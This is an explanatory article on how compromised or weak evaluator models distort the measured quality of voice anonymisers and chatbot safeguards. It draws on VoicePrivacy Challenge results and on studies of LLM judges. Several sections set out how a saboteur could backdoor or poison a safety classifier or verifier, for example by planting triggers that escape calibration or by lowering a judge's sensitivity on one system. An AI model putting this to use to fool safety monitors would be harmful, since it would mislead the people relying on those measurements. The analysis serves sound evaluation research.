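# Compromised evaluators: how a backdoored or fine-tuned verifier model can bias the measured quality of a privacy or safety mechanism

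## How one model is used to measure another's privacy or safety

In privacy and AI safety research, an evaluator is a trained model whose outputs are used to score another system, called the mechanism under test. The mechanism might be software that disguises voices, or the safeguards meant to stop a chatbot from helping with a crime. A faulty evaluator gives a faulty score, whether someone sabotaged its training or trained it badly.

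Voice anonymisation, which alters recorded speech to hide who is talking, offers a well-documented case of accidental evaluator bias. The VoicePrivacy Challenge is a recurring academic competition between anonymisers. Its organisers score each entry with a speaker verifier, a model that rates how likely two recordings are to come from the same person. The more errors the verifier makes on anonymised speech, the higher the anonymiser's privacy score. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2024) reports error rates between 40.36% and 42.75% for four of the strongest entries in the 2024 edition. Untreated speech gave 4.59% and guessing would give 50%, so these entries appeared to protect privacy well.

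The organisers then asked outside teams to build better verifiers, without changing the anonymisers or the test recordings. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues reported in *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (2025) that the best new verifiers cut the error rate by 7 to 18 percentage points, depending on the anonymiser. They concluded that the 2024 figures had overestimated the protection, though some protection remained, since the error rate stayed above 25% for the best anonymisers. The published error rates had depended on both the anonymiser and the verifier. Panariello, Meyer and colleagues treat this dependence as a risk in its own right in *The risks and detection of overestimated privacy protection in voice anonymisation* (2025).

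### From mechanism to score

In every evaluation of this kind, the mechanism under test produces outputs, the evaluator judges them, and a formula turns the judgements into a score. Two cases serve as examples throughout.

The first is the voice anonymiser. Companies that run voice assistants store their users' speech to improve the product, and European regulators class speech as biometric data. Champion (2023), in *Anonymizing Speech*, explains that anonymisation appeals to these companies, even though encryption protects better, because its output is still speech and their existing systems can process it. Most anonymisers use voice conversion, which re-renders each utterance in the voice of a pseudo-speaker, who need not exist, and tries to preserve the words and emotion. The evaluator is a speaker verifier, which turns each recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be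 similar for two recordings of the same person and different for recordings of two people.

The other case is testing a chatbot's safeguards. A tester sends the chatbot harmful requests and passes every reply to an evaluator. The evaluator may be an LLM judge, which is a language model that grades or compares the outputs of other models, or a safety classifier (also called a guard model or guardrail), which labels text as safe or unsafe. If the evaluator marks 30 of 1,000 replies as unsafe, the tester reports a 3% failure rate.

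Voice testers know who spoke in every test recording, so they can use the number of mistakes the verifier makes as the score. But chatbot testers usually don't have correct labels for new replies. They count the evaluator's labels instead, and nobody knows how many of those are wrong unless a person rereads a sample.

### The equal error rate

A voice-privacy test needs two sets of recordings. Trial recordings are anonymised utterances that a user has shared, and the attacker tries to identify the speaker. Enrolment recordings are speech from known people that the attacker already has, perhaps taken from social media. For each known person, the verifier averages the embeddings of their enrolment recordings, compares the average with the embedding of a trial recording, and outputs a similarity score.

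The tester then sets a threshold and counts every pair that scores at or above it as a match. This can produce a false acceptance, which matches two different people, or a false rejection, which misses a pair from the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, as the table shows with ten invented scores.

| Kind of pair | Similarity scores | Errors at threshold 0.40 | Errors at 0.50 | Errors at 0.60 |
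|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same speaker | 0.82, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58, 0.41 | 0 of 5 rejected | 1 of 5 rejected | 2 of 5 rejected |
| Different speakers | 0.63, 0.49, 0.37, 0.28, 0.15 | 2 of 5 accepted | 1 of 5 accepted | 1 of 5 accepted |

At a threshold of 0.50 both error rates are 20%, so the equal error rate (EER) is 20%. If P_fa(θ) is the false acceptance rate and P_miss(θ) the false rejection rate at threshold θ, the EER is their shared value when P_fa(θ) = P_miss(θ). An EER of 0% means the verifier separates the pairs perfectly, and an EER of 50%, the goal for an anonymiser, means its scores are no better than chance.

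Real tests are larger. The 2024 challenge used 997 same-speaker pairs and 20,653 different-speaker pairs, and averaged separate EERs for women and men. On untreated speech, the EER was 8.76% for women and 0.42% for men, which gives the 4.59% average quoted earlier.

Speech engineers invented the EER to rate verifiers that control access, where a high value means the verifier is poor. In a privacy test, a high value counts in the anonymiser's favour, so anything that makes the verifier worse at recognising people makes the anonymiser look better.

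### What the re-identification attacker knows

The verifier simulates a re-identification attacker, a person who wants to identify anonymized speakers. Researchers distinguish three versions of this attacker by what the attacker knows.

An ignorant attacker does not know that the trial recordings have been anonymised, and compares them with unmodified enrolment recordings using a verifier trained on ordinary speech. A lazy-informed attacker has a copy of the anonymiser and runs the enrolment recordings through it, so that both recordings in each comparison are anonymised, but still uses the ordinary verifier. A semi-informed attacker also anonymises a training corpus and trains or adapts the verifier on it. This attacker is called "semi-informed" because it does not know the random choices made for each utterance, such as which pseudo-speaker the anonymiser picked.

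That last step changes the score greatly. *LiveAnon* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists figures for several anonymisers that work on live speech. Against a lazy-informed attacker, three of them (Stream-Voice-Anon, DarkStream and TVTSyn) have nearly perfect and nearly identical EERs of 47.19%, 47.26% and 47.55%. Against a semi-informed attacker, the same three drop to 15.92%, 21.83% and 14.57%. A verifier trained on ordinary speech relies on cues that the anonymiser has removed, and retraining lets it find the cues that remain.

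The first VoicePrivacy Challenge, in 2020, used all three attackers, while the 2022 and 2024 editions used only the semi-informed one, according to Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026). This change clearly made the evaluation more realistic, but it also means that each anonymiser gets its own newly trained evaluator, for which someone has to supply the training data.

### How an evaluator learns, and how someone can tamper with it

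Most teams build an evaluator from a model that someone else has pretrained, meaning trained at length on a large, general dataset. The pretrained model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are called the base checkpoint. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset chosen for the task.

*The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, by Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, describes an official evaluator that is trained in stages. The organisers started with WavLM, a Microsoft speech model pretrained on 94,000 hours of audio, and trained it further, together with a verification network, on about 9,000 hours of voice-converted speech. Each entrant then runs a standard audiobook corpus of about 360 hours and 921 speakers through their own anonymiser and fine-tunes the evaluator on the output. *Improving the Speaker Anonymization Evaluation's Robustness to Target Speakers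 with Adversarial Learning* (2025) describes how this kind of training worked in the 2024 version. The verifier learns from labelled recordings by predicting the original speaker of each anonymised recording, using a classifier that the tester removes before the test.

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. A crude attack just makes the model worse. For example, shuffling the speaker labels in that corpus would produce a verifier that confuses speakers with one another, and testing it on clean speech might well reveal the problem.

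A backdoor is a hidden rule, learned in training, that changes a model's output when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger could be a faint tone in a recording or an odd phrase in a chatbot's reply. A backdoored safety classifier might label other text correctly but mark any text containing the phrase as safe. Ordinary test data does not contain the trigger, so the classifier's accuracy on that data is weak evidence about whether it has a backdoor. One way to plant a backdoor is to add poisoned examples to the training data. A person who controls the base checkpoint can also train one in directly before handing over the weights.

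Researchers have planted backdoors in LLM judges and in speaker verifiers used for login. Nobody appears to have published such an attack on a voice-privacy evaluator, so claims about that case are inferred from the related ones.

All of this happens during training, whereas crafted inputs can fool an evaluator that nobody has altered. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that a lone colon can make a judge wrongly pass an answer. In *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation*, Panariello, Bai and colleagues (2026) raise an anonymiser's EER from 14% to 45% by adding noise to the enrolment recordings.

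### The saboteur, and who holds what

Security papers tend to call every adversary "the attacker", which is confusing here because there are two. The re-identification attacker is a role in an honest test, and the testers want it to be as strong as possible. The saboteur tampers with the evaluator to change the result. A saboteur who wants an anonymiser to look better than it is would weaken the re-identification attacker. One who wants a competitor's chatbot to look dangerous would make the safety classifier raise more false alarms.

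A saboteur's options depend on which parts of the evaluator's development they can access. The voice column below follows the 2026 challenge rules, and the chatbot column describes common arrangements.

| What a saboteur might control | Who holds it: voice anonymiser | Who holds it: chatbot safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | The compilers of three large speech collections | Whoever gathers the text and, to a small degree, anyone who publishes online |
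| Base checkpoint | Microsoft, then the challenge organisers | The developer that releases the model, or whoever hosts a copy |
| Fine-tuning data | The entrant, by running the anonymiser over a fixed corpus | The team that builds the judge or classifier, often using public datasets |
| Labels | The compilers of the corpus, who recorded which speaker is which | Paid annotators, or another language model |
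| Choice of evaluator | The organisers | Whoever runs the test, often the chatbot's own developer |

The choice of evaluator can bias a result without any technical tampering. Outside competitions, developers normally test their own anonymisers, and Panariello and colleagues point out that this makes them both defender and attacker. A developer can choose a weak verifier in good faith. The choice has large effects even when organisers make it for everyone. One baseline anonymiser scores about 30% with the 2024 evaluator and 14% with the 2026 one, although the newer test also added comparisons between men and women.

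Control of the base checkpoint is spread across more parties than the table suggests. The plan by Tomashenko and colleagues for the contest to build better verifiers lists the outside resources that teams could use. They include models from Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and NVIDIA, university toolkits and a few personal code repositories. One entry, for a family of speech models called Conformers, is a link to a search on Hugging Face, a public site where any account holder can upload a model. Where a link led to several versions, the rules by default allowed every version available before 15 October 2024. A stranger's upload could therefore have become part of a privacy evaluator with few checks, though there is no sign that anyone abused this.

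The fine-tuning data is the most awkward item, because the party under test produces it. Under the 2026 rules, entrants must use the supplied scripts, may not change the verifier's architecture or settings, and must submit their anonymised speech, including the training portion, so that the organisers can verify the scores. These checks would expose a falsely reported score, but they do less about bad training data, since rerunning the same script on the same files would reproduce the same weak verifier.

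Something like this happened in 2024, apparently without any intent to deceive. The organisers retrained the verifiers themselves, on anonymised data that the entrants supplied. One team's two systems broke the rule that training speech must be randomised utterance by utterance, in the same way as the test speech. Tomashenko and colleagues warn that this can weaken the verifier and so inflate the measured privacy. One of the two systems had an EER of 40.36%, just above the 40% threshold for the top privacy category, and the best overall balance between privacy and usable speech in that category.

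## How an evaluator's errors change the reported score

### The measured unsafe rate

An LLM judge or safety classifier can miss an unsafe reply or flag a safe one. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of unsafe replies that it flags, and its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of safe replies that it flags. If a share θ of all replies is truly unsafe, the tester can expect to measure an unsafe rate of

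m = θ × s + (1 − θ) × f

Here θ × s counts the unsafe replies that the judge caught, and (1 − θ) × f counts its false alarms.

Suppose two defences, A and B, have true unsafe rates of 20% and 10%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. A's measured unsafe rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 22%, and B's is 13.5%. Both are a little too high, but the order is right. If the judge's sensitivity falls to 0.2 only on A's replies, A's measured rate falls to 8%. A then appears safer than B, although its true unsafe rate is twice as high.

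This kind of damage is easy to overlook. The judge still labels 80% of A's replies correctly, down from 94%, because most of them are safe and it judges safe replies as before. If A is one of ten systems that produce equal numbers of unsafe replies, the judge's overall sensitivity drops only from 0.90 to 0.83.

False alarms affect the measured unsafe rate more than missed unsafe replies do when a defence's true unsafe rate is low. For B, raising the false-alarm rate by ten percentage points raises the measured rate by nine points, while lowering the sensitivity by ten points lowers it by one. With the original judge, a defence with a true unsafe rate of 1% would have a measured rate of 5.9%, and about five points of that would be false alarms.

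False alarms distort the score more when a tester tries each harmful request many times and counts an attack as successful if the judge flags any reply. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of safe replies and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 100 safe replies more than 99% of the time.

Testers often report a judge's overall accuracy, but a judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still produce scores that aren't comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two systems both have a true unsafe rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. On the first system, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16, which gives a measured unsafe rate of 46%. On the second, those rates are 0.90 and 0.30, and the measured unsafe rate is 60%. The paper also describes a real case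 in which judges often misclassified one kind of safe reply from the chatbot Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measures how much judges vary by checking four of them against 6,642 human labels. When the testers simply asked for something harmful, one judge's accuracy was 45% on replies from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% on replies from Gemma-27B, in a sample where guessing would score 50%. These numbers probably make judges look worse than they are in ordinary use, because the annotators only saw replies that another automatic judge had already flagged, which leaves out many obvious refusals. Nobody had tampered with the judge, yet its accuracy differed by 13 points between the two models, and uneven error of this kind can reverse a ranking.

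### Correcting for known errors

If the tester knows s and f, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

θ = (m − f) / (s − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening, where an imperfect test also gives the wrong number of cases. For defence A, (0.22 − 0.05) / 0.85 gives the true 20%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). The tester has people label a calibration set of replies, estimates the judge's two error rates from it, and corrects the score on the full test. They find that for a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3, a 95% confidence interval narrower than ten points can require about 200 labelled examples, even with unlimited test data.

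The correction relies on the judge making errors at the same rates in the calibration and test sets, so s and f must match, although the true unsafe rate can differ. Lee and colleagues tested the method on human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and it reduced the bias for all six models they studied. However, they drew the calibration set at random from the same votes as the test set, so the error rates were bound to be similar.

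Now take the damaged judge and apply the correction with the old values of s and f:

| Defence | True unsafe rate | Original judge | Judge with sensitivity 0.2 on A | Damaged score after "correction" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 22% | 8% | 3.5% |
| B | 10% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 10% |

The correction makes A's score worse. If the judge's real error rates on A are s_A and f_A, the corrected score is wrong by

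[θ × (s_A − s) + (1 − θ) × (f_A − f)] / (s − f)

Dividing by s − f magnifies any mismatch. The effect is small here because s − f is 0.85, but for a poor judge with s − f = 0.1, the mismatch would be magnified tenfold.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this with real data. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions, and LLM judges marked the answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. For this judge, s − f was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

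Calibrating the judge separately on each system's replies removed the false confidence in Fiedler's biology test, but the resulting interval, from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, was too wide to be useful. PPI++ starts from the human labels for each model and uses the judge only to refine the estimate. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points.

Separate calibration would expose the damaged judge in the example, as long as the labelled replies include the kind it misses. A backdoor could go undetected if its trigger appears in the test replies but not in the calibration replies. Calibration will then give a sensitivity of 0.9, and the correction will use the wrong number. Fiedler makes the general point that a mismatch between calibration and test replies can cause a bias that these checks don't detect.

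The correction also fails when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with transaction-handling AI agents in which the judge reported no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23. With m = 0, the formula gives zero or a negative number, whatever the true rate.

### How the equal error rate responds

The equal error rate needs a different model, because it depends on how well the verifier separates two groups of scores. Suppose that the scores of same-speaker pairs and those of different-speaker pairs both follow normal distributions (bell curves) with the same standard deviation. Let d′ be the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The error rates are equal when the threshold is halfway between the averages, at a distance of d′/2 from each. So

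EER = Φ(−d′/2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. van Leeuwen and Brümmer (2013), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition*, derive the same formula. It gives an EER of 50% when d′ is 0, 30% when d′ is 1.05, and 14% when d′ is 2.13. In these terms, the drop from about 30% to 14% that Panariello and colleagues report for one anonymiser means that the newer evaluator separates speakers about twice as well.

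Real scores only roughly follow this pattern. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer found that the equal-spread assumption held well across 25 sets of telephone recordings, but they used an older kind of verifier and ordinary speech. This approximation is good enough to show which kinds of tampering matter.

Any change that keeps the scores in the same order, such as raising or lowering them all by the same amount, leaves the EER unchanged. In the ten-score example from the previous section, subtracting 0.20 from every score moves the threshold from 0.50 to 0.30, and the EER stays at 20%. After the same change, a login system with a fixed threshold of 0.50 would reject three of the five genuine pairs instead of one. A saboteur who wants to raise the EER therefore has to make the two groups of scores overlap more.

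One way is to ruin some of the pairs completely. Suppose d′ is 2.13 and a share r of the same-speaker pairs gets the lowest possible score, as it might if those recordings contained a backdoor trigger. The threshold t, measured in standard deviations above the different-speaker average, then has to satisfy

r + (1 − r) × Φ(t − 2.13) = 1 − Φ(t)

The left side is the false rejection rate and the right side is the false acceptance rate. Solving the equation gives these results:

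| Same-speaker pairs forced to the bottom | EER |
|---|---|
| 0% | 14% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 30% | 33% |
| 50% | 51% |

If a saboteur forces the scores of 30% of same-speaker pairs to the bottom of the range, a weak anonymiser looks fairly good. In the 2024 challenge, that would have meant about 300 of the 997 same-speaker pairs. The saboteur doesn't need to know which pairs match, because forcing 30% of all pairs to the bottom gives an equal error rate (EER) of about 32%.

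Even without tampering, the equal error rate (EER) can hide a serious leak. Tsaprazlis, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025), in *VoxGuard*, compared two versions of a re-identification attacker with similar EERs, 36.3% and 35.1%. At a threshold that only 0.01% of different-speaker pairs passed, the version that averaged each person's enrolment recordings recognised 0.18% of same-speaker pairs, while the version that used the single best match recognised 18.8%. Chandra, Pettenò and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure*, note that a real attacker may not want to balance false acceptances against false rejections, so a high EER can exaggerate the protection.

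### Why a bad verifier usually flatters an anonymiser

An anonymiser is only as private as it is against the strongest realistic attacker. A weak verifier can miss leaks that a stronger one would find, which makes the anonymiser look more private than it is. It can't make the anonymiser look less private, because any leak it finds by legitimate means is real.

Researchers have found the same asymmetry in other areas of privacy. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) re-tested five defences meant to stop attackers from working out whose data trained a model. When they adapted the attack to each defence and aimed it at the most vulnerable data, the measured leakage rose by about a factor of ten and the ranking of the defences changed completely. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports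 a similar result for defences against attacks that reconstruct training data, such as faces, from a model. Adapting the attack raised the measured leakage of leading defences by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59.

Making an anonymiser look less private than it is by changing the verifier is hard. If the anonymiser removes every trace of the speaker, same-speaker and different-speaker pairs get scores from the same distribution. At any threshold, the verifier accepts the same share a of both groups, so the false acceptance rate is a and the false rejection rate is 1 − a. The two are equal only at 50%, which is therefore the equal error rate. Apart from chance variation, a changed verifier can lower that rate only if it has information about the test that did not come from the voices.

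A saboteur could leak the speakers' identities to the verifier by training it on the test recordings with names attached, so that it recognises the recordings from memory. Something in the files, such as a faint sound that differs from speaker to speaker, could also reveal the identities. An evaluation can also be too harsh if it gives the attacker resources that no real attacker would have, though that is a fault in the test's assumptions.

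*Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation* (Franzreb, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports an accidental leak of this type. The anonymiser it tested transcribes speech and reads the transcript aloud in a synthetic voice, so nothing of the original voice survives. With the 2024 challenge's verifier, this kind of anonymiser gets an equal error rate (EER) of 48.2%, close to the 50% that would mean perfect anonymity. With a larger version of the verifier, the EER is 34.8%. Most speakers in LibriSpeech, the audiobook corpus used for the test, read from different books, and the larger verifier recognised them by their words. On recordings of ordinary conversation, the EER went back up to 45.9%.

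Whether 34.8% is wrong depends on what the anonymiser is supposed to hide. The figure is too low as a measure of how well it hides the voice. Vocabulary can identify people speaking in their own words, but the challenge requires anonymisers to keep the words, and the audiobook readers were reading text they didn't write.

A verifier can appear less accurate than it is by guessing badly, but it can't appear more accurate without access to the answers. An LLM judge can bias the result in either direction because its labels determine the score. A saboteur can lower the measured unsafe rate by making the judge miss unsafe outputs, or raise it by making the judge flag safe ones. Testers can therefore safely take the lowest equal error rate (EER) from several honest verifiers, but they can't fix a set of judges by always using the strictest one's labels.

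### What a saboteur might want

A saboteur could have four different aims, and some are much easier to achieve than others.

| Aim | With an LLM judge or safety classifier | With a speaker verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Make one's own system look better | Lower the sensitivity on its replies | Weaken the verifier on its anonymised speech |
| Make a rival look worse | Raise false alarms on the rival's replies | Leak labels or have the verifier memorise test speakers |
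| Shift everyone's score | Change the error rates on all replies | Weaken a base checkpoint that everyone uses |
| Change the ranking | Make the error rates differ between systems | Weaken the verifier more for some anonymisers than for others |

**Making one's own system look better.** Even if the judge's sensitivity on defence A's replies fell to zero, A would still measure 4% because of false alarms. To get a lower score, the saboteur would have to suppress the false alarms too, and a score of exactly 0% might attract attention. Someone sabotaging a voice verifier has a similar reason to hold back, because an EER well above 50% would mean that the verifier was ranking pairs backwards, which weakness alone would not explain.

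A small change in a judge's error rate can make a rival look worse. In the example, raising the false-alarm rate on B's replies from 5% to 15% would bring B's measured rate to 22.5%, just above A's 22%. A later section covers poisoning experiments on LLM judges, including an attack on a rival's score. In voice anonymisation, a saboteur who can't leak the answers can do this indirectly, by weakening the verifier for every anonymiser except the rival's.

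If s and f are the same for every system, and s is larger than f, then changing them moves all the scores but keeps the order. This could still be worth doing when there is a fixed pass mark. The 2024 VoicePrivacy competition sorted anonymisers into groups with minimum EERs of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, then ranked each group by how useful the speech remained (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026, *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*). A small shift for everyone could therefore move some entries into a different group. It would also distort comparisons over time, since a weaker verifier would make the whole field appear to have improved. Legitimate changes to the verifier also make results hard to compare over time. Kim and colleagues report their 2024 and 2026 EERs separately because the newer attacker is stronger.

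To change the ranking of anonymisers, a verifier's errors must affect some more than others, but the saboteur may not need to target any particular one. A generally weak verifier can erase the differences between anonymisers and leave their order to chance. The order can also change with the attacker. Among the three live anonymisers that Kim and colleagues list, TVTSyn has the highest EER against the lazy-informed attacker and the lowest against the semi-informed one.

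A testing rule applied equally to every defence can still favour some of them. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested a guard model that screens requests before they reach a chatbot. They used the same judge throughout, and the attacks disguised harmful requests as computer code or formal logic. The guard blocked 28 to 30 out of 100 when it read the disguised version, as it would in real use. When the testers gave it the original request instead, it blocked 98, and the measured success rate of the attacks fell from between 25% and 48% to 1%. Using the original request helped less with a defence that re-checks the chatbot's answers, and made no difference to one that takes a majority vote over several paraphrased requests.

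## Privacy overestimated by weak speaker verifiers, without any sabotage

Honest testers can overestimate an anonymiser's privacy by training the speaker verifier on unsuitable speech. In a 2025 paper, Panariello and colleagues kept each anonymiser's test recordings the same and changed only the verifier's training speech. All the recordings came from LibriSpeech, an audiobook corpus, and the verifier was an ECAPA-TDNN, the type of neural network that the 2024 VoicePrivacy Challenge required.

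They tested four anonymisers. The first three are baselines that the 2024 organisers supplied to entrants:

- B3 transcribes speech into phonetic symbols and reads them out in an artificial voice, with the pitch and loudness altered.
- B4 turns speech into a sequence of codes for its content, and a language model generates new audio from them in another person's voice.
- B5 also reduces speech to codes, then combines them with the original pitch and a new voice.
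- C1, from a 2023 paper, converts a numerical description of the speaker's voice into a description of a different voice, using a trained function.

### Training the verifier on the wrong speech

A semi-informed attacker trains the verifier on the output of the anonymiser under test. Panariello and colleagues first dropped this condition entirely, testing each baseline anonymiser with verifiers trained on the output of the other two. The table gives the equal error rates (EERs).

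| Anonymiser under test | Verifier trained on B3 speech | Verifier trained on B4 speech | Verifier trained on B5 speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| B3 | 27.1% | 37.0% | 37.3% |
| B4 | 44.2% | 29.8% | 38.7% |
| B5 | 44.4% | 41.7% | 34.3% |

Every mismatched verifier overestimated privacy, by between 7 and 14 percentage points. The one trained on B3 speech had an EER of 27% on B3 but 44% on the other two, which is close to guessing. (The paper's text gives 44% as the figure for B3's own speech, but the labels in its table and a later example both support the reading used here.)

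Each anonymiser also scored as the least private of the three when tested with the verifier trained on its own output. B5 looks the most private when each anonymiser is tested with its own verifier, but the least private when all three are tested with B5's. Comparing the anonymisers with a single verifier was therefore unfair to whichever one had supplied the training speech.

In the doctoral thesis *Voice Anonymization*, Panariello (2025) explains that this experiment represents a developer's mistake. The enrolment recordings went through the same anonymiser as the trial recordings, and only the training speech was wrong. A real attacker with the wrong anonymiser would have used it on the enrolment recordings too.

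Few developers would mix up two entire anonymisers, but one might easily change a single component between preparing the training speech and the test speech. Panariello and colleagues tried this with all three baselines. Replacing B3's vocoder, the last component, which produces the sound wave, raised the EER only from 27.1% to 28.1%. Giving B4 a new decoder that also used the text of the speech raised its EER from 29.8% to 35.8%. Replacing the component of B5 that extracts the content of the speech, near the start of the process, raised the EER from 34.3% to 43.7%.

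Published evaluations contain similar mismatches. In two papers, including the one that introduced C1, the attacker retrains part of the anonymiser and ends up with a slightly different version. T8-5, one of the top entries in the 2024 challenge, applies one of two anonymisation methods at random to each utterance, so a single verifier can't be fully matched to both. All these evaluations described their attacker as semi-informed. Panariello and colleagues conclude that the definition of semi-informed is too loose to make scores comparable.

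### When the verifier learns the fake voices

C1 had an EER of 40.8% with a verifier trained on C1's own output. When Panariello and colleagues retrained the verifier on speech with randomly chosen target voices, the EER fell to 10.4%. The test recordings were the same, so about three quarters of C1's apparent protection came from how the verifier had been trained.

This happens because C1 uses a fixed function to compute the target voice from the original voice. Two recordings of the same person give similar inputs, so the function returns similar targets, and the person gets nearly the same new voice each time.

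Suppose Alice is one of the training speakers and C1 always makes her sound like Bob. The verifier is trained to identify the original speaker, and it can do this by learning to match Bob's voice to Alice. Training then does little to make it detect any traces of Alice's own speech that survived the anonymiser.

The test recordings come from people who were not in the training speech. The attacker has also retrained C1's function, so voices map to different targets in the test than in training. The rule that Bob means Alice is therefore useless, and the verifier has learned little else. C1 looks private because the verifier makes many errors.

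Random target selection removes this shortcut. Alice sounds like someone different in each training recording, so the target voice doesn't predict the correct label. The verifier can only succeed by using cues that remain after anonymisation, and those cues also work on new people.

To check this explanation, the researchers made a version of B3 that gives each speaker a single fixed target voice. A verifier trained on that version's output had an EER of 44.8% when tested on the same kind of speech. The verifier trained on ordinary B3 speech had an EER of 27.3% on the same recordings, close to its 27.1% on ordinary B3. Fixing the target voices barely changed how well B3 hid speakers' identities, but it made the verifier trained on the output much less accurate.

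This kind of mismatch is hard to notice because the tester has used the right anonymiser. A later section describes a check that compares the verifier's errors on training speakers with its errors on new ones. The mismatch is also why the 2024 challenge required entrants to randomise their training speech utterance by utterance, the rule that one leading team broke.

But random selection doesn't always solve the problem. *Improving the Speaker Anonymization Evaluation's Robustness to Target Speakers with Adversarial Learning* examined private kNN-VC, an anonymiser that rebuilds speech from similar sounds in another person's recordings and alters their timing. When it picked targets at random from speakers of the same gender, its EER under the 2024 verifier was close to 50%. When it could pick speakers of any gender, the EER was much lower. The same-gender EER should be the lower of the two,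 since keeping the speaker's gender gives the attacker extra information.

The main cause was the verifier's size. The official verifier has half as many channels as the standard version of the same network, which limits how much it can learn. With the standard size, the EERs for two settings of the anonymiser fell to 22.4% and 17.0% on the same test recordings.

Even the larger verifier encoded a lot of information about the fake voices. The researchers attached a second classifier to identify the target voice from the verifier's embedding. In the stronger setting with same-gender targets, this classifier was wrong on 8.4% of held-out recordings, while the classifier for the original speaker was wrong on 87.8%. The two tasks aren't equally hard, because the training speech had 921 original speakers and only 100 target voices, but the gap is still very large.

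They then used adversarial learning to remove the target information. During training, a step called gradient reversal flips the target classifier's training signal before it reaches the verifier, so that the verifier learns to produce embeddings from which the target is hard to guess. The researchers switched this on gradually after six of the ten rounds of training. The target classifier's error rate rose to about 99%, and the verifier became better at recognising people behind same-gender targets:

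| Anonymiser | Same-gender targets: before | Same-gender targets: after | Any targets: before | Any targets: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private kNN-VC, stronger setting | 17.4% | 15.9% | 19.1% | 19.4% |
| Private kNN-VC, weaker setting | 11.8% | 10.2% | 13.6% | 12.4% |
| B5 | 17.4% | 13.9% | 18.4% | 18.9% |
| Original kNN-VC | 5.2% | 5.0% | 6.3% | 6.5% |

These are averages of three training runs, and some of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. The gain for B5 with same-gender targets is clear, but for private kNN-VC, a larger verifier mattered far more than adversarial learning.

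### What outside teams found

The VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge defines an anonymiser's privacy as the lowest error rate that any attacker achieves. Eleven teams submitted attacks on the three baseline anonymisers and four leading entries from 2024. According to Tomashenko and colleagues, the best attacks cut the equal error rate (EER) by 25% to 44% of its original value. One team built the best attack on six of the seven anonymisers by adapting a verifier that already worked well on ordinary speech.

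*VoxATtack* (2025), a later paper on the same seven anonymisers, lists results for individual attacks and adds its own. One of its verifiers is also an ECAPA-TDNN, so it can usefully be compared with the official one.

| Anonymiser | Official 2024 verifier | Best challenge attack | ECAPA-TDNN retrained for *VoxATtack* |
|---|---|---|---|
| T12-5 | 42.8% | 25.5% | 26.8% |
| T25-1 | 42.1% | 27.7% | 31.4% |
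| T8-5 | 41.3% | 24.9% | 27.4% |
| T10-2 | 40.4% | 22.6% | 30.3% |
| B5 | 34.3% | 25.5% | 26.3% |
| B4 | 30.3% | 19.5% | 19.3% |
| B3 | 27.3% | 20.5% | 21.4% |

The stronger attacks lowered the leading entries' scores more than the baselines' scores, erasing much of the lead. T12-5 is B5 with a smoother pitch curve. The smoothing seemed to add more than 8 points of privacy against the official verifier but added almost nothing against the best attack. B5 also moved ahead of T8-5 and T10-2, so a developer who had chosen between these systems by their 2024 scores could have picked the less private one.

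The last column shows that retraining the same kind of verifier was enough to strengthen the attack. Averaged over the development and test recordings, the retrained ECAPA-TDNN's EERs were 4.5 to 14.1 points lower than the official one's. *VoxATtack* attributes this to the choice of training settings. That is probably only part of the explanation, because the retrained network also started from weights already trained to recognise thousands of speakers in ordinary recordings.

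A model given only the transcripts also did surprisingly well. Its average EER was 35.8%, which beats the official verifier on all four leading entries. The subjects of the audiobooks explain some of this, but doing worse than a transcript-only model is still a poor result for a verifier that had the audio.

Even the stronger attacks probably miss some of what a real attacker could use. *Multimodal Speaker Verification as a Threat to Speaker Anonymization* (2026) combined several utterances from each person and added information about their words and intonation. Linguistic cues survived anonymisation particularly well and became more useful with more utterances. The paper concludes that tests using single utterances and audio alone may overestimate privacy.

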